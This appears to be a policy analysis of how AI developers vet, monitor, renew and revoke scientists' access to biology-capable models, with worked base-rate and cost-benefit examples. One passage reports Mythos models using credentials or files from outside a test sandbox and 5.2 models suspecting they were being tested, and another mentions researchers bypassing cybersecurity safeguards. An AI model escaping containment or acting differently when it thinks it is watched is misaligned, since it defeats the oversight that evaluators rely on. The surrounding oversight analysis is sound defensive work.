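Misuse by approved users is presumably rare, so even good monitoring will mostly flag honest users. Suppose a developer has 20,000 approved users, two of whom are misusing their access, and its software flags 90% of misusers and 0.5% of honest users in a month. It would flag about 100 honest users and at most two misusers. These rates are assumed, and real software would probably be less accurate because the work it monitors is so ambiguous.

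On average, the software flags 1.8 misusers (90% of 2) and about 100 honest scientists (0.5% of 19,998), so fewer than 2% of the people it flags are misusers.

Bayes' theorem gives the proportion of correct flags as *ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)*, where *p* is the proportion of users who are misusing access, *s* is the proportion of misusers whom the software flags and *f* is the proportion of honest users it flags. Here *p* is 0.0001, so the result depends mostly on *f*. Catching every misuser instead of 90% of them would hardly change it. For half the flags to be correct, the software could flag only about one honest user in 11,000 each month, instead of one in 200.

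A flag raises the probability that a particular user is misusing access from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 57. That justifies having someone read the user's queries, but not shutting down a laboratory without reading them.

The workload is manageable too. If a specialist needs two hours for each flag, 100 flags take 200 hours a month, enough work for one or two people. The uneven distribution of flags is a harder problem. Suppose 2,000 of the users are virologists, and the software flags 4.6% of them each month but only 0.05% of everyone else. The total is still about 100. But if each month's flags are independent of the others, about 43% of the honest virologists will get at least one flag in a year, and the people the programme was meant to help will have to explain themselves most often.

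#### What a second signal changes

Now suppose a reviewer compares each flagged user's queries with the approved project and finds that 5% of the flagged honest users and 80% of the flagged misusers are working outside their project. About 5 honest users and 1.44 misusers remain flagged, so 22% of the remaining flags are correct.

The reviewer might add another signal, such as an attempt to hide the user's location. Anthropic cut off the researchers in Tom's Guide's report partly for this reason. The last row below assumes that half the remaining misusers hide their location, and that 5% of the remaining honest users appear to do so because they are travelling or using a private network.

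| What the developer checks | Honest users still under suspicion | Misusers still under suspicion | Flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queries only | 100 | 1.8 | 1.8% |
| Queries and project | 5 | 1.44 | 22% |
| The same, if 20% of flagged honest users have drifted from their project | 20 | 1.44 | 6.7% |
| The same as row two, if only 20% of flagged misusers are outside their project | 5 | 0.36 | 6.7% |
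| Queries, project and hidden location | 0.25 | 0.72 | 74% |

The third row describes a realistic case in research. The doctoral student's question about transmissibility looks dangerous and falls outside the application, in both cases because a legitimate project has developed since the application was written. Updating the application promptly would therefore improve monitoring and keep the university from breaching its agreement.

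The fourth row shows what happens when misusers plan ahead. A scientist who has described a plausible vaccine project can ask many dangerous questions that fall within its scope. In such cases, the comparison misses most of the people it should catch.

Each extra test also misses some misusers. With all three tests, 74% of the people flagged are misusers, but the developer finds only 36% of all misusers. The developer should therefore use the extra signals to decide which of the 100 flagged people to review first, and still review the rest.

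### Misuse spread over many sessions

The 90% in the example depends on the software recognising misuse even when someone divides it into harmless-looking parts, which is difficult. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, compares this to a problem in banking. After governments required banks to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, some customers split their payments across several days or accounts.

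Banks have an advantage over AI developers here because they can add up separate payments. Four payments of $3,000 total $12,000 wherever they come from. Biology questions have no common unit, so software has to assess what the doctoral student's scattered questions would together enable someone to do.

*BioFirewall* addresses a narrower version of the problem, in which the parts are genetic designs. Its session monitor checks across requests for pieces that could fit together, the cumulative scale of the work, and coordinated changes at several places in a genome. Sequences are easier to combine than ordinary questions because a computer can check whether their ends join. Still, the paper calls its monitor "necessary but not sufficient" and lists new ways of disguising a design among the problems that remain open.

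Anthropic's announcement of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, its system for finding misuse spread over sessions and accounts, gives no detection rate. OpenAI's system card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 doesn't give one either. Both documents do tell a university what the companies look for.

A developer could measure how well its monitoring detects misuse by approved users by planting test accounts. Biologists working for the developer would receive approved accounts and try to obtain a dangerous result in small steps over several months, while the monitoring team worked as usual without knowing which accounts were tests. The developer would then publish how many test accounts the team caught, how long that took, and how many honest virologists the team flagged in the same period.

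The test would need a fair number of accounts. If the team caught 20 out of 20, the developer could claim with 95% confidence only that it catches at least 86% of such attempts. To support the 90% in the example, the team would have to catch 29 out of 29. Even then, the result would apply only to attackers who behaved like the testers, and real attackers may be more patient.

### When the university reviews its own alerts

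Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer's staff read the flagged conversations. Anthropic says that a human reviewer still helps to confirm real misuse and clear false alarms.

The best argument for self-review is that the university can find out things a developer cannot. A reviewer who sees the doctoral student's question can go and look at her laboratory notebook. The biosafety office can check whether anyone has ordered the second virus. With 100 honest scientists under suspicion for every two misusers, quick access to such facts would spare many people a frightening letter from an AI company.

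Sending alerts to the university instead of a developer keeps unpublished work inside the institution, so the university may accept closer monitoring. The university also already has powers over its staff that a developer lacks, such as locking a freezer.

A university has reasons not to find misuse by its own researchers. If it confirms a case, it could lose the exemption, a large grant and its reputation, and the professor under suspicion may be the person who brought in the grant. If the principal investigator is the named lead, an alert about their conduct could go directly to them. Banks have compliance departments that are separate from the people they monitor, but a small biology department may have nobody who both understands the work and is independent of the suspect.

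The anthrax investigation faced an extreme version of this problem. The FBI needed experts to examine the spores and turned to the Army institute where Ivins worked. He was one of the scientists who helped. The people best able to interpret dangerous biological work often do such work themselves, so excluding everyone with a possible interest can leave an investigation without enough expertise.

A less obvious problem is that each institution's reviewers would see too few flags to gain experience. If the 20,000 users are spread over 1,000 institutions, about 100 flags a month gives each institution roughly one every ten months. If the two misusers stay where they are, at least 998 of the institutions will never see a correct flag, and their reviewers will learn to treat flags as false alarms. A developer's team would see all 100 flags each month and might notice that two universities had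 received similar ones.

Self-review may also be impossible on some plans. OpenAI's *Service terms* mention that ChatGPT Enterprise administrators may be able to read users' content and logs, but list only adding, removing and suspending users as powers of ChatGPT Business administrators. The virology group's Rosalind Academic Plan is based on ChatGPT Business, so the PI may control who has an account without being able to see what anyone has asked.

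On balance, the university should review its own alerts first, as long as it doesn't make the final decision. A reviewer from outside the department could have five working days to close an alert with a written reason, and an independent virologist could recheck a random fifth of the closed alerts. If the university wrongly closed three alerts about a misuser, there would be about a 49% chance that the virologist would recheck at least one. The university would have to agree to these rechecks in its contract, because OpenAI's published terms don't give anyone the right to do them.

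## Renewing and rechecking approval

A developer approves an institution based on facts that were true at the time, and re-verification checks whether they still are. An auditor might reach a given virology group only once in many years, so renewal may be the only regular occasion when anyone outside the group reviews its whole approval.

Employment information probably goes out of date fastest. If each of the group's five members has a 15% chance of leaving or changing role within a year, there is a 56% chance that at least one will. Identity is more stable, but checking it once covers very little. OpenAI asks the person applying for the GPT-Rosalind research preview for government identification and basic business details. OpenAI then knows who applied, but not who will be using the group's accounts months later.

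The project can change even when its members stay the same, as it did when the group added a second virus. Controls can lapse without anyone intending it, for example when the named lead retires or the quarterly account review slips to once a year. A government can add a university or company to a sanctions list at any time, so a collaborator who was acceptable in January may be barred by June. Users' nationality can also suddenly matter. When the US government blocked foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had no immediate way to verify users' identities, according to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*.

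The developer can also replace the model, which changes what the approval allows even if the laboratory has stayed exactly the same.

### Renewal dates and the duty to report changes

According to press accounts, teams with standard access under Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program renew every year, while high-risk use, with the biology blocks removed, needs renewal every six months for each project. Anthropic's page on Mythos 5.2 directs life scientists to the program but gives no renewal period, so applicants should ask for the renewal date in writing.

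The reported split makes sense. A classifier that still blocks some topics may catch a project that drifts into them. Once the developer removes the blocks, someone has to ask whether the project has changed, and a year is a long time between checks.

OpenAI sets no fixed renewal date in either its biology addendum or its help page for GPT-Rosalind. It relies on the customer's duty to report changes and on its own right to ask for more documents, so an approval stays open until the customer or OpenAI acts. If the virology group never writes to OpenAI, the company cannot tell whether nothing has changed or the PI has forgotten the duty to report.

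OpenAI reviews a group again if that group asks to move from GPT-Rosalind's Discovery tier to Research, but this recheck doesn't cover groups that never ask. A laboratory that stays on Discovery could keep its original approval for years, even if its staff and projects were all replaced.

### When a new model replaces the approved one

Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and had replaced it twice by 9 November, when it published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A one-year approval granted in June would by then have outlasted two versions of the model.

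Differences between versions can be large. On the benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, according to Anthropic. On protein design, the score rose from 79.1% for Mythos 5.1 to 85.1% for Mythos 5.2. A reviewer who weighed the risks of the June model was judging a noticeably weaker scientific assistant than its successor, although neither benchmark measures how much a model would help someone make a weapon.

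A successor can also be safer in some ways. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain an AI agent, on tasks most of which could not be solved without escaping. Help Net Security reported that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. This improvement helps laboratories that leave agents running unattended. However, the 5.2 models more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

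Anthropic lets approval for cybersecurity work carry over to new models. In October 2026, its *Cyber Verification Program* replaced its single level of access with three tiers, each including "new models moving forward". Anthropic makes no such promise to life scientists on its Mythos 5.2 page, so an approved biology group should check whether its approval will cover the next model before planning an experiment around it.

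OpenAI is stricter with GPT-6 Rosalind Research. A customer approved to use another GPT-Rosalind model through the API does not automatically get access to this one. In Enterprise workspaces, OpenAI has also added a two-week "Admin Preview", during which the model is off by default, even for organisations that already have Research approval. An administrator can turn it on for approved users during the preview and choose the settings that will apply afterwards.

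The preview gives a university time to decide who needs the stronger model. But this check is left to the customer, and an administrator could quickly turn the model on for every approved user without asking what they do. An administrator who leaves the model off should still check the setting on day 15, because OpenAI describes the model as off by default only during the preview.

Requiring a full application for every new version would be excessive. Two replacements in five months is a rate of nearly five a year, and most of the applications would describe the same people doing the same work. A developer could instead carry approvals forward when its own tests find no meaningful increase in biological risk, and require a new decision when they find one. The weakness of this rule is that the developer decides whether an increase is meaningful, but also wants customers to adopt the new model.

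### Fixed dates compared with event-driven checks

Fixed renewals happen on a set date, while event-driven checks happen when something changes, such as when someone resigns or starts a new project. The difference matters most for people who leave, because with fixed renewals alone they could keep their access until the next renewal date.

Suppose a developer has 200 approved users at one company, and 15% of them leave or change role each year, leaving 30 approvals outdated. If these changes are spread evenly over the year and a yearly check closes every outdated approval, the number of outdated approvals rises from zero just after one check to 30 just before the next, and averages 15. In general, with *N* users, a yearly turnover of *r* and *T* years between checks, the average is *NrT/2*.

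| How often someone checks | Outdated approvals just before a check | Average number open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every three years | 90 | 45 |
| Every year | 30 | 15 |
| Every six months | 15 | 7.5 |
| Every three months | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| Every week, against staff records | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Most people who change jobs never log in to their old account again, so 15 open approvals don't amount to 15 cases of misuse. But the owners of those accounts would be unlikely to notice if somebody else started using them.

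Halving the renewal period halves the average number of outdated approvals but doubles the paperwork. A weekly check against staff records does far better and could run automatically, but the figure of 0.3 assumes that the records include every relevant change. If 18 of the 30 people left the company and 12 moved to another team, a list of current employees would still include those 12. If nobody noticed the moves until the yearly renewal, about six outdated approvals would be open on average. At universities, doctoral students may be on the student register instead of the payroll, and visiting scientists may be on neither, so the check should use a list of each laboratory's members if the university keeps one.

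The institution is better placed than the developer to run the match because it already holds the records and doesn't need to send them anywhere. OpenAI lets API customers manage membership through synchronised groups. In most systems of this kind, removing someone from the organisation's directory also removes them from the service. The virology group has no API access, so the departed postdoc's account stays open until the PI remembers to close it.

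Event-driven checks also miss some events. If the company's system failed to register one departure in ten, three outdated approvals a year would stay open. Without renewals, 15 would be open after five years, as many as yearly checks alone leave open on average. Adding a yearly renewal would close these each year and keep the average at about 1.5, which is a good reason to use both.

Users can also lose access for reasons unrelated to safety. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a customer who had passed the checks for the company's cybersecurity programme described losing access in July 2026 only because the account was no longer on an eligible paid plan. The customer then got stuck at a request to retry verification, and wrote that support staff could not override the result. This is one unverified complaint, but the same failure could interrupt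 a laboratory's experiment because a university's payment card had expired. A short grace period would be sensible for late payments or missing forms.

#### Changes to the project

If the virology group starts work on a second virus, the change won't appear in any staff database, but the university's biosafety committee might know about it, because laboratories usually need its approval before they bring in a new pathogen. The committee could add a question to its form asking whether the project uses an exempted AI model. If the PI ticked yes, the office could remind them to update the application to OpenAI before the work began.

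This would miss work done only on a computer, which may not need the committee's approval. A group analysing the second virus this way could still ask the model all the questions that worry a developer. The developer might learn about the work if the renewal form asked for a new description of the project.

Renewal could also give the developer better evidence than it had when the group first applied, because it could compare the application with what people had actually asked. Short retention periods limit that comparison. Under Anthropic's 30-day rule, a reviewer at a yearly renewal would normally have records of only about the last month, unless the safety systems had flagged something earlier. A group whose project moved away from its stated purpose in spring and returned to it by autumn would look consistent. This is another reason to keep a running summary of each project's topics.

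### How the United States rechecks people who handle dangerous pathogens

The Federal Select Agent Program regulates who may possess, use or transfer the pathogens and toxins that the US government considers most dangerous. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run it together. In the early 2020s it covered somewhat more than 200 organisations.

An organisation has to register before it can hold a select agent such as the anthrax bacterium. The registration covers only the specific agents, work and location, and lasts at most three years. If the virology group's second virus were a select agent, the university would have to amend its registration before the work started.

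Each person who needs access must also pass a security risk assessment. The FBI takes the person's fingerprints and personal details and searches criminal, immigration and national security databases for reasons to refuse. The law bars, among others, people who face charges for serious crimes or have been convicted of them. It also bars citizens of countries that the United States designates as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent US residents. Approval lasts at most three years.

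The programme's three-year interval is longer than the renewal periods that the press reports for Anthropic, but renewal is not its only check. If it were, a group of 200 users with 15% annual turnover would have an average of 45 outdated approvals. The programme avoids this by requiring each organisation to appoint a Responsible Official, who must notify the government immediately when someone's access ends and explain why. The official must also have the registered laboratories inspected every year. Government inspectors can also visit without warning.

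The assessment is a search of records, so it will not identify a scientist with a clean history and a new grievance. In 2012, after the anthrax letters, the government added rules for the most dangerous agents, known as Tier 1. Institutions must now assess people's suitability before giving them access to these agents, keep assessing it afterwards, and have procedures for staff to report worrying behaviour, whether their own or a colleague's.

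Registration and inspection can still miss a serious fault. In 2015 the US Defense Department learned that Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah registered with the programme, had for about a decade been sending other laboratories live anthrax in samples it believed it had killed. A private company in Maryland discovered the problem when it tested its sample and the bacteria grew. An inspector could confirm that Dugway had a procedure for killing the spores and that staff had signed the forms, but the procedure didn't reliably kill them.

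#### What would work for AI access

The Responsible Official is the role most worth copying. Unlike the virology group's named lead, who may work for the PI, a Responsible Official must have the authority to act for the whole organisation and must pass the FBI's assessment too. The organisation can also appoint alternates, so the post need not be empty when an official retires.

Developers could also borrow the practice of approving people and work separately. A new postdoc in the virology group would need to be checked, but the university would not have to describe the vaccine project again. Adding the second virus would require a decision about the project but no new identity checks.

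The programme publishes yearly reports on its registrations, risk assessments and inspections. Developers could do the same for their exemptions without naming any laboratory.

The FBI's part is much harder to reproduce. A developer cannot search national security databases, and a university's background check will be weaker. The FBI's assessment also depends on American law and records, which makes it a poor model for vetting researchers elsewhere, such as the virologist in Taiwan who could not get institutional access to OpenAI's models. Lying on a developer's renewal form may also risk little more than the contract, whereas lying to the Select Agent Program risks prosecution.

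Losing access to a model also differs from losing access to a select agent, because the scientist keeps every answer they have read or copied. With a select agent, the vials should stay in the freezer, and an inspector can compare them with the inventory. A renewal check can stop further questions to a model but can't recover earlier answers, so a late check does more harm than it would with a select agent.

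A three-year approval suits anthrax because a stored sample of the bacterium changes little in that time. But a three-year approval for Mythos would cover about 14 upgrades at the pace of Anthropic's 2026 releases.

### Small laboratories and renewals that nobody reads

Frequent renewal is hardest on the smallest groups. Suppose one renewal takes 12 hours of work, shared between the PI, the university's lawyers and its security office. If the virology group had two high-risk projects and renewed each every six months, renewals would take 48 hours a year, or nearly ten hours per member. A company with 200 users and ten such projects would need 240 hours, or just over one hour per user, and could hire somebody to do the work.

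A small laboratory under this pressure will probably copy last year's answers, and the developer has reason to let it because reading the forms carefully takes so much time. With 1,000 approved institutions and two high-risk projects at each, renewal every six months would produce 4,000 forms a year. Reading each for an hour would occupy two or three people full-time. Reading each for ten minutes would take fewer than 700 hours, but a reviewer with ten minutes will mostly check that the boxes are filled in. The developer would then learn almost nothing from a process that took a week away from the laboratory's research.

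The developer could renew approval less often and rely on the PI to report changes. That suits a stable group with an honest PI, but it fails when a disorganised PI doesn't report that a postdoc has left, and the postdoc's account stays open. Alternatively, the developer could make each renewal shorter and harder to complete by copying the last one. It could send the PI a list of active accounts with the date each was last used, and ask the PI to confirm each person's current post. It could also ask for a new paragraph about the project without displaying the old one, then compare the two. This might take an hour for a group with nothing new to report, and the lawyers would not need to see the renewal unless the terms had changed.

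The hour would not stop a PI who lies, and every successful renewal may make the developer trust that PI a little more. Developers should therefore not treat several clean renewals as evidence of good intent, since such renewals are better evidence that the group keeps its records in order.

A developer could check with fairly little effort whether its renewals had become a formality. At 15% turnover, about 56 of every 100 five-person groups should have at least one change of staff or role to report each year. If only five in 100 reported one, either the groups are far more stable than assumed or most of the PIs are copying their old answers. The developer could then ask a random sample of universities for current staff lists.

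## Suspending and revoking access

Everyone can prepare for a renewal date, but a suspension may have to start without warning, before anyone knows whether a scientist has done something wrong.

Suppose OpenAI's software flags the virology group's doctoral student for a series of questions about the second virus. OpenAI could suspend access while someone investigates. It could narrow the exemption by restoring the biology blocks for the second virus, or by closing the student's account and leaving the other four open. It could revoke the approval, so that the group would have to apply again. Or it could refer the student to the authorities, such as the police or a biosecurity agency.

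Each step needs its own decision. An out-of-date application might justify revocation but not referral to law enforcement. If OpenAI suspects a serious crime, it might refer the student first and leave her account open for a day, because a sudden freeze would warn her. Referral is also the hardest step to reverse, since OpenAI can reopen an account in minutes but can't retract a name it has given to the FBI.

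### What OpenAI may do "in its sole discretion"

The fifth clause of the biology addendum lets OpenAI take "any action it deems necessary, in its sole discretion" to protect its services "or its business". Examples in the clause include ending access without a refund, adding new limits and going to court. The list is not exhaustive, so OpenAI could also refer a user to the authorities under the same clause.

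The wording makes this power very wide. The clause protects OpenAI's business as well as safety, so the company could cut off a laboratory whose work was safe but embarrassing. The test is also what OpenAI "deems" necessary, so a university could not establish that OpenAI breached the contract just by proving the student innocent. It would have to argue that OpenAI acted in bad faith. American courts generally expect the parties to a contract to act in good faith, but they are often reluctant to use that duty to override an express grant of sole discretion.

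The addendum has no notice period, no duty to give reasons, no deadline for a decision and no appeal. OpenAI has a good reason to omit the notice period, since 30 days' warning would give someone misusing the access 30 more days of answers. It could also argue that detailed reasons teach people how to avoid detection. But neither argument justifies leaving an honest laboratory without an answer for months. A fairer clause would keep OpenAI's sole discretion for the first ten days, then require it to outline its reasons to the university and have someone who did not make the original decision review it.

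Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026, updated in July) lists warnings, suspension and termination as possible responses when a user breaks the company's policies, commercial terms or rules on supported regions. Banned users can appeal. Between January and June 2026 the company banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans.

About one appeal in ten therefore succeeded. People who think they were wrongly banned are more likely to appeal, so this rate can't be applied to all bans. Overturned bans were 0.4% of all bans, but that figure probably understates the mistakes because some wrongly banned users leave without appealing. The total number of bans also rose sharply from the 1.45 million that Anthropic (2026) reported for the previous six months, and the figures cover every kind of violation, so they give a biology group very little idea of its own chances.

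An approved group should be easier to judge than an anonymous account because it can show a reviewer its biosafety approval and laboratory notebooks, and name a colleague who will answer questions by phone.

### From the flag to the decision

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published parts of their process for suspending and revoking access. The table covers OpenAI's addendum and both companies' public pages on safety and data. The contracts that participants sign may add steps.

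| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flag | Signals described in general terms | Signals described in general terms |
| Human review | By specialists where available | By a small set of approved reviewers |
| Freeze | At any time, without notice | Listed as a possible response |
| Contact with the institution | No duty in the addendum | The customer gets the alert if it uses Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
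| Preservation of records | Logs kept longer if needed to prevent harm | Flagged conversations kept for up to two years |
| Decision | Sole discretion, with no deadline | No deadline in the Transparency Hub |
| Restoration or removal | No appeal in the addendum; customers using Private Safety Processing can contest a flag | Appeal open to banned users |
| Notice to others | Not covered in the addendum | Shared with other developers and authorities in some cases |

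If OpenAI ran the process well, the software might flag the student at two o'clock on Friday. A reviewer who knows some virology would read her questions by four, see that the second virus is missing from the application, and freeze only her account, so the other four members could keep working.

The reviewer secures the records before contacting anyone. This matters most when the university stores the logs itself, because its system may delete them automatically after a few weeks, and a person under suspicion might delete other copies. OpenAI then calls the university's research integrity office instead of the principal investigator, who may be involved or may want to avoid an investigation. The addendum gives the university 24 hours to report misuse, but it sets no deadline for OpenAI to tell the university about a suspicion.

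On Monday the integrity office confirms that the biosafety committee approved work on the second virus and that the student's notebook matches her questions. There was still a breach, because nobody updated the application. OpenAI restores her account on Thursday, keeps the second virus blocked until the PI sends a new project description, and records that it found no evidence of harmful intent. This record would help her if her account were flagged again next year.

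If the evidence had confirmed misuse, OpenAI would have to decide whom to tell. Sharing a confirmed case makes sense because a group that loses access to one developer's model can apply to another. Sharing every flag would be a mistake, since most flagged users are honest and a false suspicion at one company could shut a scientist out of every company's models. A developer that shares a finding should also share any later correction.

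### Stopping agents and closing shared keys

Closing a person's account may not stop work they have already started. Suppose a scientist at an approved company sets an agent to design proteins over the weekend. The agent runs on the company's server and uses the team's shared key. If the developer closes only the scientist's login, the agent can keep sending requests until somebody disables the key.

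A complete freeze has to cover the user's open sessions, the keys that person could use, any scheduled jobs, and any agents that the user's agent started. The developer can refuse new requests from all of these, but it can't cancel an order the agent has already placed with a DNA supplier or stop a laboratory robot that is working through a list of instructions. Someone at the company has to do that, and needs to know which steps are safe to interrupt. Cutting power to a robot halfway through handling a live culture could be more dangerous than letting it finish.

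When a team shares one access key, the developer cannot cut off a person suspected of misuse without cutting off the whole team. Separate keys for each person or project avoid this problem, but the team has to set them up before anything goes wrong.

Developers also need to act quickly when keys are stolen. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes criminals who stole AI keys from companies they broke into and used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If a thief used a biology team's key this way, the developer might suspend the scientists it was stolen from.

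### When a suspension is worth its cost

How sure should a developer be before it suspends someone? Let *p* be the chance that a flagged user is misusing access, *C* the cost of suspending an honest user, and *H* the harm that suspending a misuser would avert. On average, a suspension costs *(1 − p)C* and averts *pH*. It is worthwhile when *pH* is greater than *(1 − p)C*, which rearranges to:

*p > C/(C + H)*

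If *H* equals *C*, the developer should suspend access only when misuse is more likely than not. If *H* is 99 times *C*, a 1% chance of misuse is enough to justify suspension.

In the earlier example of 20,000 approved users, the monitoring software flagged about 100 honest users for every 1.8 misusers. Suspending everyone flagged is worthwhile only if *H* is more than about 56 times *C* (100 divided by 1.8). If each wrongful suspension costs $10,000 in lost work, the suspensions cost honest scientists about $1 million, so stopping each misuser has to avert at least about $560,000 of harm.

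| Evidence against the user | Chance of misuse | *H* must exceed | If *C* is $10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A flag | 1.8% | 56 × *C* | $560,000 |
| A flag, and work outside the project, when many honest projects have drifted | 6.7% | 14 × *C* | $140,000 |
| A flag, and work outside the project, when few honest projects have drifted | 22% | 3.5 × *C* | $35,000 |
| A flag, work outside the project and a hidden location | 74% | 0.35 × *C* | $3,500 |

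Nobody knows *H*. It is only a fraction of the cost of an epidemic, because most misusers would fail and some would succeed without the model. If an epidemic would cost $500 billion and there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that suspending a misuser would prevent it, *H* is $5 million and a flag alone justifies suspension. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, *H* is $50,000 and the developer needs evidence that the work was outside the project. No known data would settle which estimate is closer to the truth.

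In the same example, a random user has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a misuser. If *H* were above about $100 million, then under the formula the developer should suspend every user, flagged or not. Somebody who believes *H* is this large should oppose the exemptions themselves, since faster suspensions would not solve the problem.

In practice the developer can usually read the queries before deciding whether to suspend access. Suspending first then prevents only the harm that a few more hours of access would allow. For most biology this harm is small, because bench work takes weeks. It is larger if a user seems to need only one more answer to do something dangerous, or has an agent sending hundreds of requests. So a developer should normally review first, as long as the review takes hours and not months.

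Narrowing the exemption lowers *C*. Blocking only the second virus might cost the group $1,000 instead of $10,000 while averting most of the same harm, and the figure for a flag alone would then fall to $56,000. *C* grows as a suspension continues, and the suspicion weakens if the reviewers find nothing, so a suspension that was reasonable on Friday may be unreasonable three weeks later. Every suspension should therefore have an end date that the developer can extend only with a written reason. For a team working on a vaccine during an outbreak, a week's delay could lead to deaths, so the developer would need much stronger evidence before suspending access.

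### The biology accounts Anthropic banned

The formula assumes that a suspension stops the user. Anthropic's September report gives some reason to doubt this, at least for unvetted users.

The report describes five biological cases, alongside many others involving hacking, weapons and fraud. Two were the mosquito-borne virus grant and the bird flu project. In the third, a reseller was secretly passing on access to more than a dozen customers. One of them used Claude to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application on how the family of viruses that includes smallpox evades the immune system. The last two involved using computers to design venoms and toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes.

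Anthropic blocked requests about a grant on a mosquito-borne virus and, when it investigated, found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer its models. In May 2026, Anthropic closed the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that disguised the users' locations, and told the affected AI developers and government authorities. The platform's operator was back within days. Within weeks, the operator was using subscriptions under new identities, and the platform was sending sensitive biology questions to other companies' more permissive models.

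None of the five cases involved Fable or Mythos, and Anthropic does not describe any of the users as having an exemption, so the cases provide little evidence of how well revocation works on an approved laboratory. It might work better there, because a university would have to reapply under the same name and the developer would probably notice, whereas a reseller can invent a new customer in minutes.

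Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, nor does it present the cases as evidence of an imminent threat. In the toxin cases, its formal reason for the bans is that users evaded its regional restrictions. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Anthropic would have banned these users for the same science if they had worked in a supported country under their own names.

News coverage was less cautious. The New York Times headline, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, emphasised an aim that Anthropic said it could not confirm. Business Standard reported some scepticism about the company's claims, and there are several grounds for it. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, countries and specific biological agents, so independent experts cannot judge whether the work was unusual. WDBO, a Florida radio station, noted that the company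 was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn. Anthropic's report also concludes that dangerous biology needs trusted access programmes and data retention, both of which the company was already promoting.

In Anthropic's defense, naming the scientists could have put them in danger. The company also disclosed that a banned operator came back within days, which a company that only wanted to look good would be unlikely to volunteer. It also disclosed that when it checked 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

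### The June 2026 cut-off

A group can lose access even though nobody suspects it of anything. On Friday 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of the order as 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter containing the order.

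Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could bypass some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company later found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws. The legal basis was also contentious. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the use of export control law unprecedented because the Commerce Department was applying it to the mere use of a model.

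| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models |
| 12 June | The government issued its order and Anthropic disabled both models |
| 26 June | The government allowed Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifted its controls on Fable 5 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on Anthropic's own products |

Fortune (2026) reported that the partial return in late June covered a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Before Fable 5 came back, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. It also promised to give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, to report serious misuse quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic called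 these commitments and did not describe them as conditions for lifting the order.

Users had almost no warning. According to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public, a US government order*, the programmer Simon Willison saw his requests to Fable 5 start failing. The hosting company Vercel, which passes customers' requests to AI models, cut off access for all its users and told them it did not know whether the model would return.

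The effect on biology was probably small, since Fable 5 was blocking nearly all biology questions at the time and only cybersecurity partners had Mythos 5. A biologist who used Fable 5 to write analysis code would have lost access for about 19 days but could have switched to another Claude model. The same order would do much more damage now that life scientists have access to Mythos, because a laboratory might have planned months of work around a model that no substitute matched.

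In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. With such controls, a developer could have kept most of the virology group online and cut off only the postdoc from abroad. That would make complying with an order much less disruptive. It might also make such orders more common and longer-lasting, because a government would face much less pressure to reverse an order quickly if it shut out a few hundred foreign postdocs rather than every customer of a large American company.

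### Whether suspensions deter misuse

The best public record of how sanctions on vetted scientists work comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP) holds genetic and health data about research participants. Access works much as it does for an AI exemption. Scientists apply through their institutions and describe their projects, and a committee decides whether they may have the data.

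By July 2018 NIH had approved 42,292 requests and found 38 violations, or about 0.1%, according to its *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations*. Many were mistakes by NIH or by the people who submitted data. NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018) lists what the agency did in each case, including 14 suspensions of fixed length.

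| Length | Number | What the researchers had done |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One month | 1 | Emailed unencrypted data to approved colleagues |
| Two months | 1 | Put data on an outside cloud service |
| Three months | 6 | Did research outside the approved request, or posted participants' information publicly |
| Six months | 6 | Published or presented results too early, broke the limits attached to the data, or exposed the data to unapproved users |

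In another case, NIH suspended a researcher until a committee had checked whether the researcher could identify participants. NIH did not permanently exclude anyone. Most researchers had to submit a new request once the suspension ended, so NIH's suspensions were penalties with a waiting period, unlike a developer's temporary freeze during an investigation.

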